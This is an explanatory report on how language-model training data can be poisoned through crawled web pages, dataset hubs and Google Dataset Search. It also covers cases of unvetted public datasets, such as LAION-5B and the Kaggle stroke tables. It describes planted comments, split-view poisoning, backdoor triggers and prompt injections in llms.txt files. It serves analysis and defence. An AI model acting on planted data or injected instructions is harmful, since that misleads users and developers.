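# Data poisoning through dataset search engines and web crawling

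## How training data is gathered and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well across an enormous number of examples, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the result. Developers write few of these examples themselves. They download datasets published by others and copy text from the open web, where anyone can add to it. No human reads most of this material before a model trains on it.

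### Why developers use other people's data

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the computing power, the model learns language, facts and some ability to reason from very large amounts of general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent using smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

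The large AI companies publish little detail about either stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they are the best worked example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (the word pieces a model reads), followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and general knowledge. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, pretraining and midtraining the larger model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more.

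Developers use text from outside sources because they need more than they could write themselves. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, 5.9 trillion tokens is more than four trillion words, which would take one person writing 10,000 words a day over a million years.

Commercial models need at least as much. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for its model Claude Opus 5. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of crawled web pages), datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected, licensed material, some user conversations and text that other models generated. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers name well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without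 giving the version, and that none names the particular websites it crawled, so an outsider usually cannot look up whether a model was trained on a particular page.

### Three routes into a training set

Suppose a developer wants medical questions and answers for post-training. She might search for them on a dataset search engine (Google Dataset Search is the main one) or browse a hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where users upload files for others to download. She first sees each dataset's metadata: its name, description, creator and download address. The uploader usually wrote all of it. She can open the file and read some rows, but if there are a million, she will read very few of them.

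Datasets also incorporate other datasets. The LaTeX scientific papers in Olmo 3's training data came from Proof-Pile-2, whose creators had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Anyone using the last dataset in such a chain also relies on whatever checking was done on the earlier ones.

Some datasets contain only links to files. This is common for images, where a maintainer publishes web addresses with captions and each user downloads the pictures separately. The file a user downloads may therefore differ from the one the maintainer saw. In split-view poisoning, an attacker gains control of an address after the maintainer has collected the link and changes the content before users download it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe the general weakness: an outside source can change without notice, and the change enters the dataset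 unnoticed unless the developer recorded the source's state at the time of collection.

Text crawled from the web is by far the largest source of training data for language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Olmo 3's pretraining collection and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two widely used open datasets. An attacker can poison crawled data by putting ordinary text on an ordinary web page, without uploading a dataset or buying a web address, as long as the text makes it into the training set.

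(The routes run together in practice. Olmo 3's developers took mathematical web pages from FineMath, a ready-made dataset whose makers had themselves filtered it out of Common Crawl.)

### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a retired mechanic keeps a blog about restoring old bicycles, and a visitor comments on his page about brake cables, recommending one brand over another. The mechanic decides what goes on the page and whether comments appear without his approval. He also controls robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of the site that web crawlers should not visit. On a quiet hobby blog, he may not look at the comment for months.

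Whoever runs the crawler then decides which pages to collect. Common Crawl is a non-profit with about 18 staff that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its crawler, CCBot, finds pages by following links and reading the site maps that owners publish. It prioritizes addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a site connects to the rest of the web through links. It obeys robots.txt and slows down when a server has trouble responding. None of these steps checks whether a page is true, and no editor could check all 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 archive. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample, not a complete copy, that generally holds only part of any site. The bicycle page might therefore appear in one month's crawl and be missing from the next.

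CCBot stores the page as the server first sends it, without running the page's scripts, so it captures a comment written into the page itself but misses an advertisement that a script would load. Other crawlers run the scripts and save the finished page. Common Crawl never alters an archive file after writing it, so the October copy will still have the comment even if the mechanic deletes it next week.

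Now the model's developer takes over, with a curation pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl archives with a cutoff at the end of 2024. A program pulled the readable text out of each page, and then the cutting began:

| Step | What the program examines | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Blocklisted spam and adult sites, length, odd symbols, repetition, stock spam phrases, whether the text is English | 38.8 billion |
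| Exact duplicates | Whether two documents have the same hash, a short fingerprint of the text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Whether two documents match almost completely | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Stretches of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |

The mechanic's page is in plain English, of normal length, and on a respectable site, so there is no obvious reason for any of these rules to remove it. The near-duplicate step could help the commenter a little, because it keeps the most recently crawled copy in each group. If there is an older copy without the comment, the step is more likely to keep the newer copy that includes it.

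Two classifiers then process the remaining documents. One sorts them by topic into 24 categories, and the other scores their quality. The quality classifier was trained using collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and general web text as bad ones. The researchers then set the final mixture by training many small models on different blends and comparing the results. They dropped low-scoring web text and repeated the highest-scoring text. In one illustrative setting, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. A sentence planted on a page with a very high score could therefore appear in the training data more than once.

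People choose the rules and thresholds and programs apply them, but no one checks whether the recommended brake cable is any good. *CORTEX* (2026), a proposal for organising web text, compares existing pipelines and marks DCLM, whose filtering Olmo 3 closely follows, as having no assessment of factual accuracy. Graf and colleagues add that these filters score whole documents and were designed to catch low-quality text rather than attacks. A one-line comment under a well-written article is therefore only a small part of the text being scored.

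Olmo 3's pipeline seems fairly typical of published pipelines. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion and a blocklist of addresses reduced that to 39.1 billion. *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of such pipelines "largely homogeneous". It is harder to know how far this holds for the leading companies. Anthropic (2026) mentions deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods for its recent models, but gives no thresholds or counts.

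### What counts as poisoning

The comment about brake cables is an error if the visitor sincerely liked the brand and was wrong, but it is poisoning if the visitor sells the cables and hoped that future chatbots would repeat the recommendation. The wording could be identical in both cases, and a model would then learn the same thing from it.

Distinguishing poisoning from honest mistakes matters mostly because people who make honest mistakes don't adapt to defenses. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it, which sincere bloggers don't do. Joint guidance from the US NSA and partner agencies likewise lists maliciously modified data separately from data drift, the gradual change in the data a system receives. Propaganda written for human readers is harder to classify, because it can end up in a training set even if its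 writers never thought about models. Strictly, such a case falls outside the definition, but often nobody can establish the writers' intent.

Two other problems spread through the same channels and are often called poisoning too. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind several image generators. This was a grave failure of vetting, but nothing suggests that anyone put the material there to alter a model. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. That code targeted the computer, whereas poisoned data takes effect only through training and can be stored in a text file that is harmless to the computer.

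A poisoner may have several aims. One is to plant a belief, as in the brake-cable comment, so that the model favours a brand, repeats a claim or tells a story a certain way whenever the subject comes up. Another is to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears, and only then does what the attacker taught it. Other attackers simply want worse answers, such as nonsense in response to questions on some topic, or an assistant that complies with harmful requests. These aims overlap (nonsense that appears only after a trigger phrase is both a backdoor and degradation), but they differ in how easily a developer would notice them. Broad damage should show up in routine tests. A backdoor can go undetected if no tester happens to use the trigger, and a planted preference between two brands may look like an ordinary opinion.

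The amount of poison also matters. Researchers report it as a poison rate, which can be a share of documents or a share of tokens. If one page in a million carries a planted comment of 40 words, and each page has 1,000 words, the poison rate is one in a million by documents but one in 25 million by words. Comparing a document rate with a token rate can therefore be badly misleading.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, called poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. The cases it lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from new input after release. Graf and colleagues assume a far weaker attacker, who uses websites as any visitor can and doesn't know which pages a crawler will fetch. If that attacker can succeed, NIST's premise is too strong, because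 leaving a comment requires no control over the training process.

### Training and retrieval

The bicycle page can also reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval, without being used for training. A user asks which brake cable to buy, and the chatbot searches the web, opens the page and repeats the comment. The model's parameters don't change, and if the mechanic deletes the comment, the chatbot won't find it the next time it fetches the page. Deleting the comment doesn't change a model already trained on the old copy, however. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same distinction between training datasets, which shape the parameters and stay fixed at the version used, and retrieval collections, which an operator can update without changing the model.

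Anthropic, for example, says that ClaudeBot collects pages that may go into training, Claude-User fetches pages needed to answer a user's question, and Claude-SearchBot gathers material to improve search results. A site owner can block one of these bots and admit the others.

Attackers can also target retrieval by publishing a misleading page for chatbots to find, or by hiding instructions in a page or an email that an AI agent will read. Hiding instructions this way is called prompt injection, which NIST classifies separately from data poisoning. People probably confuse retrieval attacks with data poisoning because the result may look identical to the user, with a chatbot confidently repeating something false.

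Prompt injections, which are written to manipulate a model when it reads them, can also end up in training data. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files (notes that site owners write for language models) from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. Developers build training sets from this archive.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Documents about a system, such as technical reports and the EU summaries, record what a developer says it collected and filtered. They can establish that a route into the training data exists, but seldom which pages entered that way. A well-documented case proves that something happened at least once, but not how often. Field measurements count things such as the crawled pages that carry comments or the expired addresses in a link dataset. These counts show how large an opening is, whether or not anyone has used it.

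Simulation can show how much poison survives data processing without touching real sites. Graf and colleagues put test comments into saved copies of web pages, ran the copies through Olmo 3's text extraction and filters, and measured what share of the comments survived. A private pipeline could be stricter or laxer. In controlled training, researchers train matching models with and without poison and compare their behaviour, which gives the clearest available evidence of the poison's effects. These experiments are limited in scale. The largest model Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion.

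Auditors of deployed models question chatbots that people use and count the false or slanted answers. Tracing a bad answer to its source is difficult. If web search is on, the answer may come from a page the system opened seconds earlier. Even with search off, it may come from an unintentional error in the training data, or the model may have made it up.

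## How a dataset search engine finds and lists a dataset

The developer looking for medical questions and answers can start with Google Dataset Search, which Google launched as a public beta in September 2018. It works much like ordinary web search, except that each result is a dataset's metadata. Google's software collects this metadata from web pages, but Google doesn't host the data itself.

### What the owner writes

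To get a dataset listed, its owner adds markup to the page that describes it. This markup is a block of labelled text that software reads and visitors don't see. The labels come from one of two public vocabularies. Websites use Schema.org to tell search engines whether a page is about a recipe, a job or a dataset. Many government portals use DCAT, the Data Catalog Vocabulary, which is a standard from the web standards body W3C. The owner doesn't have to submit anything to Google, because its crawler can pick up any public page that has the markup.

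Here is a short invented record, with the rules from Google's *Dataset (Dataset, DataCatalog, DataDownload) structured data*, a guide for site owners:

| Field | What the owner entered | Does Google require it? |
|---|---|---|
| name | Everyday Patient Questions with Nurse Answers | Yes |
| description | 40,000 questions from patients, each with an answer written by a registered nurse | Yes, between 50 and 5,000 characters |
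| contentUrl | The address of a file on the owner's site | Yes, if the record lists a download |
| creator | Lakeford University Hospital | No, only recommended |
| license | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | No, only recommended |
| sameAs | The address of a page about the same dataset on another site | No, only recommended |

All of this information comes from the owner and is unverified. He could name the hospital as creator without having worked there, attach a licence he has no right to grant, or point sameAs at a respected dataset that his file doesn't match. The required fields are no more reliable, since nobody checks that nurses wrote the answers. Google recommends adding standard identification numbers for people and institutions. These identify which Lakeford hospital the owner means, but they don't show that the hospital had anything to do with the file.

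Many owners leave the optional fields blank. In *Google Dataset Search by the Numbers*, Benjelloun, Chen and Noy (2020) counted how often each field was filled in across 28 million datasets. About 85% named a provider, but only 35% gave a licence, 14% named authors and 13% used sameAs. A developer who rejected every dataset without a named author would have lost about six in seven. The researchers compiled these statistics without checking that the entries were accurate, and they warn that a dataset marked as free may turn out not to be free when someone tries to download it.

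Google offers owners a tool for testing their markup, but the tool checks only the form of a record. Google warns in its guide that a page can still break the rules with spammy content that the tool won't detect. Google can later penalise a page by ignoring its markup.

### From the page to the results list

Dataset Search relies entirely on the crawl that Google already runs for ordinary web search, so it won't list a page that requires a login or blocks crawlers in robots.txt. *Google Dataset Search* (Noy, Burgess and Brickley, 2019) describes how software then breaks the markup of a crawled page into three-part statements called triples, such as "this dataset – has creator – Lakeford University Hospital". The software keeps the triples from pages that declare a dataset and combines the ones about each dataset into a record.

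At this scale, the records contain many kinds of errors and need cleaning. Noy and colleagues found dates written out as sentences in several languages, latitude swapped with longitude, and titles swapped with identification numbers. Programs convert the common variants into one standard form and merge fields that owners tend to confuse. Burgess and Noy (2018) explain in *Building Google Dataset Search and Fostering an Open Data Ecosystem* that the values for "publisher" and "creator" may both appear to the searcher as "provided by". This makes the results more uniform, but the developer can't tell from that line whether the hospital made the dataset or only published it. Cleaning also leaves a false entry unchanged if its format is correct.

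Next, the software tries to match names in the record to Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of organisations, places and other things. It chooses between candidates using other words on the page and the rule that a provider should be an organisation. "CAMRA", for instance, could be the Chilbolton Advanced Meteorological Radar or the Campaign for Real Ale, but on a page that mentions clouds and vapour it probably refers to the radar. Noy and colleagues describe no step in which Google asks the organisation whether the dataset is its own, so a record that falsely names a real hospital as the creator could be linked to that hospital's entry.

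The software then groups copies. It takes combinations of fields, such as the title with the description or the title with the download address, strips out spaces and symbols, and computes a hash of each combination. Records that share a hash go in the same group. If record A matches C, and C matches B, all three go in the same group even if A and B have no hash in common. Google runs this first within each site, to remove repeats, and then across sites, to find the same dataset in different repositories. The hashes come from these fields, so two records can match even if their files differ.

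Finally, the service indexes the records and ranks them for each search. It starts from Google's ordinary web ranking, because in 2018 there were no large studies of how people search for datasets. That ranking doesn't work especially well for datasets, because many of their pages are obscure and the differences between their scores often mean little. Google added other signals, including the quality of the metadata and citations in scholarly papers. Citations are some evidence that other people found a dataset useful, though Burgess and Noy call the citation counts approximate. Good metadata is weaker evidence, because the dataset's owner writes it.

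Small sites do appear in the results. Over two weeks in May 2020, datasets from about 2,600 domains, more than half of those in the index, appeared in the top 100 results for a search.

When the developer clicks on a result, she sees the cleaned-up record and the sites that carry the dataset. Benjelloun and colleagues explain that Google decided not to show download links there, so that people would read about the data on the publisher's page before taking it. That visit is a useful check against poisoning, though Google didn't design it as one. A visitor might notice that a hospital's dataset is on a website with no visible connection to the hospital. Google later added previews of some tables, but a preview may show only the first few rows, depending on the licence (Noy, 2023, *Updates for Google Dataset Search*).

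### Why Google let providers decide what a dataset is

Noy and colleagues adopted the definition that "anything that a data provider considers to be a dataset is a dataset." A table, an image, a map or a folder of mixed files can qualify. Google's current guide also lists files of trained model parameters as an example.

Google kept its definition of a dataset loose because it wanted a group of students to be able to join the system as easily as a national archive. Other search tools had started from a list of repositories. DataMed covered 75 biomedical repositories, and Open Data Portal Watch covered more than 260, mostly run by governments. Such tools miss any repository their makers haven't heard of, and any results a scientist puts on her own website. When Google interviewed scientists, journalists and other people who use data, many said that outside a niche community nobody could list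 all the places where datasets are published, even for a single discipline. A stricter definition would also have required someone to enforce it across fields that store data in very different ways.

Noy and colleagues acknowledge that an open system makes it harder to ensure the quality of search results. For a developer worried about poisoning, another drawback is that nobody decides whether to trust a repository before its datasets appear, as someone would when compiling a list of approved repositories.

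A list of approved sites would offer only partial protection, though, because some of the best-known repositories accept uploads from the public. An attacker could put a bad dataset on an approved site. The list would still keep out the attacker's own website, which probably matters most when that website imitates a real institution.

Openness led to growth. In the autumn of 2016, about 500,000 web pages had schema.org dataset markup, half of them from the US government's data portal. By March 2020, the index held 28 million datasets from 3,700 domains. Ten large domains supplied 65% of the datasets. But the records listed about 100,000 distinct providers, and 87% of these had published fewer than ten datasets each, so a developer can't know many of the providers by reputation.

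The listings also change quickly. Benjelloun and colleagues found that 37% of the addresses in the index in June 2019 were no longer there in March 2020, because the pages had moved, disappeared or lost their markup. About 11% of datasets had a DOI, a permanent identifier that can keep pointing to a dataset after it moves. If a dataset has no DOI, a developer who later checks where her training data came from may not find it at the original address.

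### Whether copies make a dataset more credible

Since so little in a record is verified, a sign of quality that the owner doesn't control would help. Noy and colleagues write that a dataset that appears in several repositories is often widely used, which gives some indication of its credibility.

Multiple copies can be a sign of a dataset's quality, because people tend to copy datasets they find useful, and a university library that hosts a copy may have looked at it first. If the developer found her dataset of nurse answers in three medical archives with their own reviewers, she would have reason to trust it more than a file on an unknown site. Grouping the copies also lets her download from the repository she trusts most.

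The evidence that two records are copies is usually indirect. Noy and colleagues estimate that about 25% of dataset descriptions were likely copies of a description on another site. Fewer than 1% had an explicit sameAs link to another domain, so at most about one copy in 25 had such a link. Google inferred the rest from matching text and addresses. Noy and colleagues say that any of these signals can fail and that providers can misrepresent them.

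The groups are also small. About 83% contained two records and 15% contained three, although the largest had 58. A dataset found in several repositories is therefore usually in only two.

A second listing may not reflect anyone's judgement of the dataset. The sample record in Google's guide describes a storm database listed in the US government's data catalogue, with a sameAs link to a page at the agency that compiled it. The catalogue's listing doesn't mean that a second group of meteorologists checked the data. An owner can also post the same file in two places with almost no effort.

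Copies are good evidence of quality only if the people who made them chose the dataset independently and had some way of judging it. Dataset Search can't establish either from a matching title and description. Noy and colleagues don't test whether datasets with many copies are more accurate than datasets with one, so their claim is best read as a plausible guess about popularity. A popular dataset can still contain errors, and every copy made before someone notices them will contain them too.

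### Pages that turn out not to describe datasets

Letting providers decide what counts as a dataset led to some strange listings. Noy and colleagues had already seen job advertisements marked up as datasets. To keep the results useful, Google's team manually checked sites that had added several hundred marked-up pages in a week, followed up user reports, and kept a list of addresses to exclude. *Dataset or Not?* (2021), by Alrashed, Paparas and colleagues, reports that they found product pages for books and industrial supplies, pages giving one stock's price on one day, company profiles, currency converters, lists of synonyms and class exercises. Pages explaining what a file extension is for were "surprisingly prevalent".

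Checking by hand took a lot of work and missed the smaller sites, so the researchers trained a classifier to do it. They started with 223,000 pages from about 4,500 hosts (a host is roughly a website), and about half the pages really described datasets. They labelled whole hosts at a time, because a site that misused the markup almost always misused it everywhere. They also kept pages from the same host out of both the training set and the test set at once, so that the classifier couldn't do well just by recognising a site's standard layout.

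The simpler of the two classifiers used only the dataset's name, its description and the most prominent words on the page. Adding more information, such as the creator, the dates and whether there was a download link, made almost no difference. At a setting where 95% of the pages it accepted were real dataset pages (its precision), the simpler classifier found 96.7% of the real dataset pages in the test (its recall). The best of the older web-page classifiers tested found 66% at the same precision.

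Then they ran it on every page in Google's collection that had dataset markup with at least a name and a description, more than 600 million pages in all. They gave each host the label that most of its pages received, then applied that label to all of the host's pages. By this measure, 61% of hosts and 84% of pages did not describe datasets.

Those figures leave out the ten largest hosts with misused markup because those hosts held 40% of all non-dataset pages and would have skewed the results. Including them would raise the share of pages from 84% to about 90%.

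A possible concern with these numbers is that real datasets were much rarer in the full collection than in the labelled pages. A classifier that works well on an even mixture can accept a larger proportion of junk when most of its input is junk. A second test mostly addresses this concern. The researchers hand-labelled 250 hosts that the classifier had accepted and 250 that it had rejected, none of them in the original labelled set, and found 96% precision and 99% recall.

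Some of the site owners behind the 84% were probably trying to rank higher in search results, and others seem to have been honestly confused, so the figure is not a rate of attack. Alrashed and colleagues write that the misuse is "not necessarily malicious" and note that "dataset" is such a general word that people may think it applies to almost anything. A shop that marks a product page as a dataset isn't trying to change how a model behaves. Our developer would lose a few seconds on such a page and go back to her search.

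A poisoned dataset is a different problem, because its page really does describe a dataset and the classifier ought to accept it. The classifier doesn't examine the rows of the file. The invented record about nurse answers would get the same score whether nurses or a company selling supplements had written the answers. Alrashed and colleagues say they studied only whether a page is about a dataset. They note that individual entries can't be taken at face value either, and leave that question for later research.

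Judging pages by their host creates a further gap. On a site where anyone can upload, a bad upload passes if most of the site's other pages pass. Figshare, a repository where researchers upload their own work, supplied 1.3 million datasets to the 2020 index.

### Dataset Search in 2026

Google's *An Analysis of Online Datasets Using Dataset Search* (2020) put the index at 31 million datasets from 4,600 domains in August of that year. Noy reported 44 million in January 2023, an increase of about 40%, while the number of sites had nearly tripled. Developers therefore had many more publishers to assess, and on average each one offered fewer datasets to judge it by. Growth in datasets may have slowed since then, as *Discovering Datasets on the Web Scale* (Russell and Dugall, 2024) gives 45 million datasets from 13,000 sources. Google doesn't seem to have published a count for 2025 or 2026.

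These records now reach fewer casual searchers. From around the start of 2023, someone who searched for data on Google's main page could see a section of results from Dataset Search, which showed three datasets and a link to more. In November 2025, Google's *Latest documentation updates* stated that only Dataset Search uses dataset markup, not Google Search. The change was part of an effort to simplify the main results page. The records still reach people who go directly to Dataset Search, who are presumably the most likely to download something.

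Even that tool has been unreliable recently. *Google Dataset Search Not Returning Search Results* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on October 15, 2026, that every search came back empty, including those Google suggested. Schwartz had been told that the problem had already lasted 24 hours, and he suspected that Google would fix it soon.

Developers also have newer ways to find data. In 2024, the industry group MLCommons released Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning that builds on schema.org's dataset vocabulary. An ordinary record might give only a file's address, so the developer has to work out what the file contains. A Croissant record can also describe how the file is organised, such as which column holds the questions and which holds the answers, so that a program can load it without custom code. Eclair is a set of tools that AI agents can use to search for datasets and load them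 this way.

This saves a lot of tedious work, but with Croissant and Eclair, an agent could go from a search to a loaded dataset without anyone reading the publisher's page, unless the developer adds a review step. Google had left download links out of its results to encourage people to visit that page. The agent could do some checks itself, such as looking for the dataset on the hospital's own website, but it would need instructions to do so and a good reason to distrust a well-written record.

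A Croissant record can include a hash of each file, which lets a program detect whether the file has changed since the owner wrote the record. The hash will still match if the file was poisoned before then. Version 1.1 of Croissant also adds fields for provenance.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a model this way

Noy et al., Benjelloun et al. and Alrashed et al. report no case of someone listing a dataset on Dataset Search to poison a model. They do report spam, mislabelled pages and unreliable entries, which is enough to show that an attacker could get a poisoned dataset listed.

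None of the three groups mentions poisoning, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. They were studying metadata and had no reason to look for planted examples in the files or check whether anyone had trained a model on them. They also finished by 2021, before chatbots were widely used and there was as much to gain from influencing one.

Poisoning that reached a developer through a dataset search engine would be hard to recognise. Dataset Search sends people to other sites to download data, so a developer who found poisoned data in a file would probably trace it to the site that hosted it. Unless she had kept a note of how she found that site, she might never connect the poisoning to the search engine.

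## Cases in which unvetted public datasets caused harm

Several public datasets have caused harm after many people used them without checking them. Their faults varied, and none of the cases below is a confirmed example of data poisoning.

| Dataset | What was wrong | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children's faces labelled for autism | Nobody could confirm the diagnoses | Bad data |
| Patient records for predicting stroke and diabetes | Nobody could establish where the records came from | Bad data |
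| LAION-5B | It linked to images of child sexual abuse | Illegal data |
| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC | Critics objected to how the creators had collected pictures of people | Privacy and consent |
| A dataset that Hugging Face processed in July 2026 | It let an intruder into the company's systems | Malicious code |

### Photographs labelled for autism

In 2019 a retired engineer named Gerald Piosenka downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism, added a comparison group, and uploaded the collection to Kaggle. It had more than 2,900 faces, half of them labelled autistic. Researchers trained neural networks to tell the two groups apart, and dozens of their papers passed peer review. The Transmitter recounts this history in *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* (December 2025).

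The photographs don't identify the children, so nobody can check whether any particular child has autism. The two halves of the dataset also came from different places. The comparison photographs came from across the internet, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. A network might therefore score well just by learning how pictures on autism websites tend to differ from other pictures. One of the retracted papers, published in April 2025, reported 91% accuracy. Testing the network on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two groups would still differ in the same way.

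Early on, a Kaggle user raised the question of consent in a comment, and Piosenka replied that all the images were public and that he was trying to help children get diagnosed sooner. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and two other Kaggle users posted what seem to be copies.

Springer Nature noticed the problem only in late 2025. It was about to investigate one article when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, warned it about another that contained "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. Both articles used Piosenka's photographs. Springer Nature searched its catalogue for other work that used them, decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and alerted other publishers.

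The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset. By March 2026 Springer Nature had finished most of its retractions, and the engineering body IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles. But Becker's Behavioral Health reported that several papers from other publishers were still available with no retraction.

### Patient records that nobody could trace

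In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 published studies with prediction models built from two popular Kaggle datasets of patient data, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They checked both datasets against nine items in a reporting standard for such models, such as when, where and how the data were collected. Both scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the lead author's university.

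The tables also looked suspicious. They contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, whereas real hospital records usually have many gaps. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), Gibson said that basic checks would have exposed this immediately. Several papers gave a source for the data, but they disagreed. Two attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, one to the World Health Organization among others, and another to health records from McKinsey, the consulting firm.

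Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been in clinical use, as well as a medical device patent that cited one model and 86 review articles that cited the studies. This evidence calls for caution because the claims that Retraction Watch describes, such as that one model had successfully diagnosed a stroke and another was going into a local heart clinic, come from the researchers who wrote the papers. Some of them had also given doubtful accounts of where their data came from. None of the studies appeared in policy documents, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Harm to patients is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a patient who received the wrong treatment because of these datasets.

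The datasets' popularity made the problem worse. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, publicly questioned one paper, its corresponding author responded by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026. In July a new preprint defended its use of the stroke table by noting that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure taken from Barnett's own work criticising the table. Noy and colleagues had suggested that wide reuse gives some indication of a dataset's credibility, but here many of the users were apparently relying on one another.

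Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it depends on its community to report metadata and provenance, and that the two tables broke none of its rules. Its spokesperson said that synthetic data is legitimate on the site, but that people should use such datasets for benchmarking and development, not as evidence for medical decisions.

A third dataset supposedly contained photographs of 1,024 different stroke patients, but it included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, several other film stars, and many people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes the face droop. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used it to train a stroke detector. Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright. Kaggle had taken the dataset down by July 2026, according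 to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

The dataset's Kaggle page now shows an error with no explanation. Kaggle says it tells uploaders why it removed their dataset, but it didn't answer a question about how it informs users. If someone had poisoned the file, a developer who downloaded it last year would presumably have received no warning either.

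Whoever produced the stroke and diabetes tables may have invented the patients, but nothing suggests they were trying to change a model's behaviour. Barnett guesses that they wanted something to put on their CVs, since Kaggle rewards popular uploads with rankings and badges.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, that the German non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Google confirmed it had used LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen.

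David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating a public dataset in September 2023, after a tip from a researcher who had seen keywords suggesting that it might contain child sexual abuse material (Fortune, 2023). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, using tools such as PhotoDNA, which can recognise a picture even after small changes. He also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those that had matched. The researchers didn't view the material themselves. They reported it to child protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI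 Images Removed*.

The 1,008 links were about one in every 5.8 million in the dataset, so someone who checked 10,000 random images would have had roughly a one in 580 chance of seeing even one of them. Thiel could find them because other organisations had spent years building lists of what to look for.

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023. It says that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. It also says that researchers should warn the organisation responsible before they tell the press. According to LAION (2024), the group then obtained lists of hashes from Thiel, the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and compared them with hashes of its own images, which let it find the illegal entries without opening any pictures. It had computed its own hashes in early 2023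 as a defence against poisoning, so that downloaders could reject any image that someone had swapped.

The comparison produced 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION calls this an upper limit and thinks most of the remaining links were already dead. But the limit applies only to images on the lists, because an abuse image that no organisation had recorded would not have matched.

LAION had run filters before the original release, but they weren't enough. Most of the matched images had scored above 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how likely an image was to be unsafe. For the new version, LAION removed images above that score if their text also contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset), the great majority of them presumably legal. LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024.

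Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel's report had recommended ending distribution of such models where feasible. Around the time of the re-release, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but that couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers. LAION also had to ask everyone who held the old dataset to switch to the new one or delete the entries missing from it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* attributes the underlying difficulty to the lack of a central authority hosting the images in such a dataset.

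NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier.

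### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

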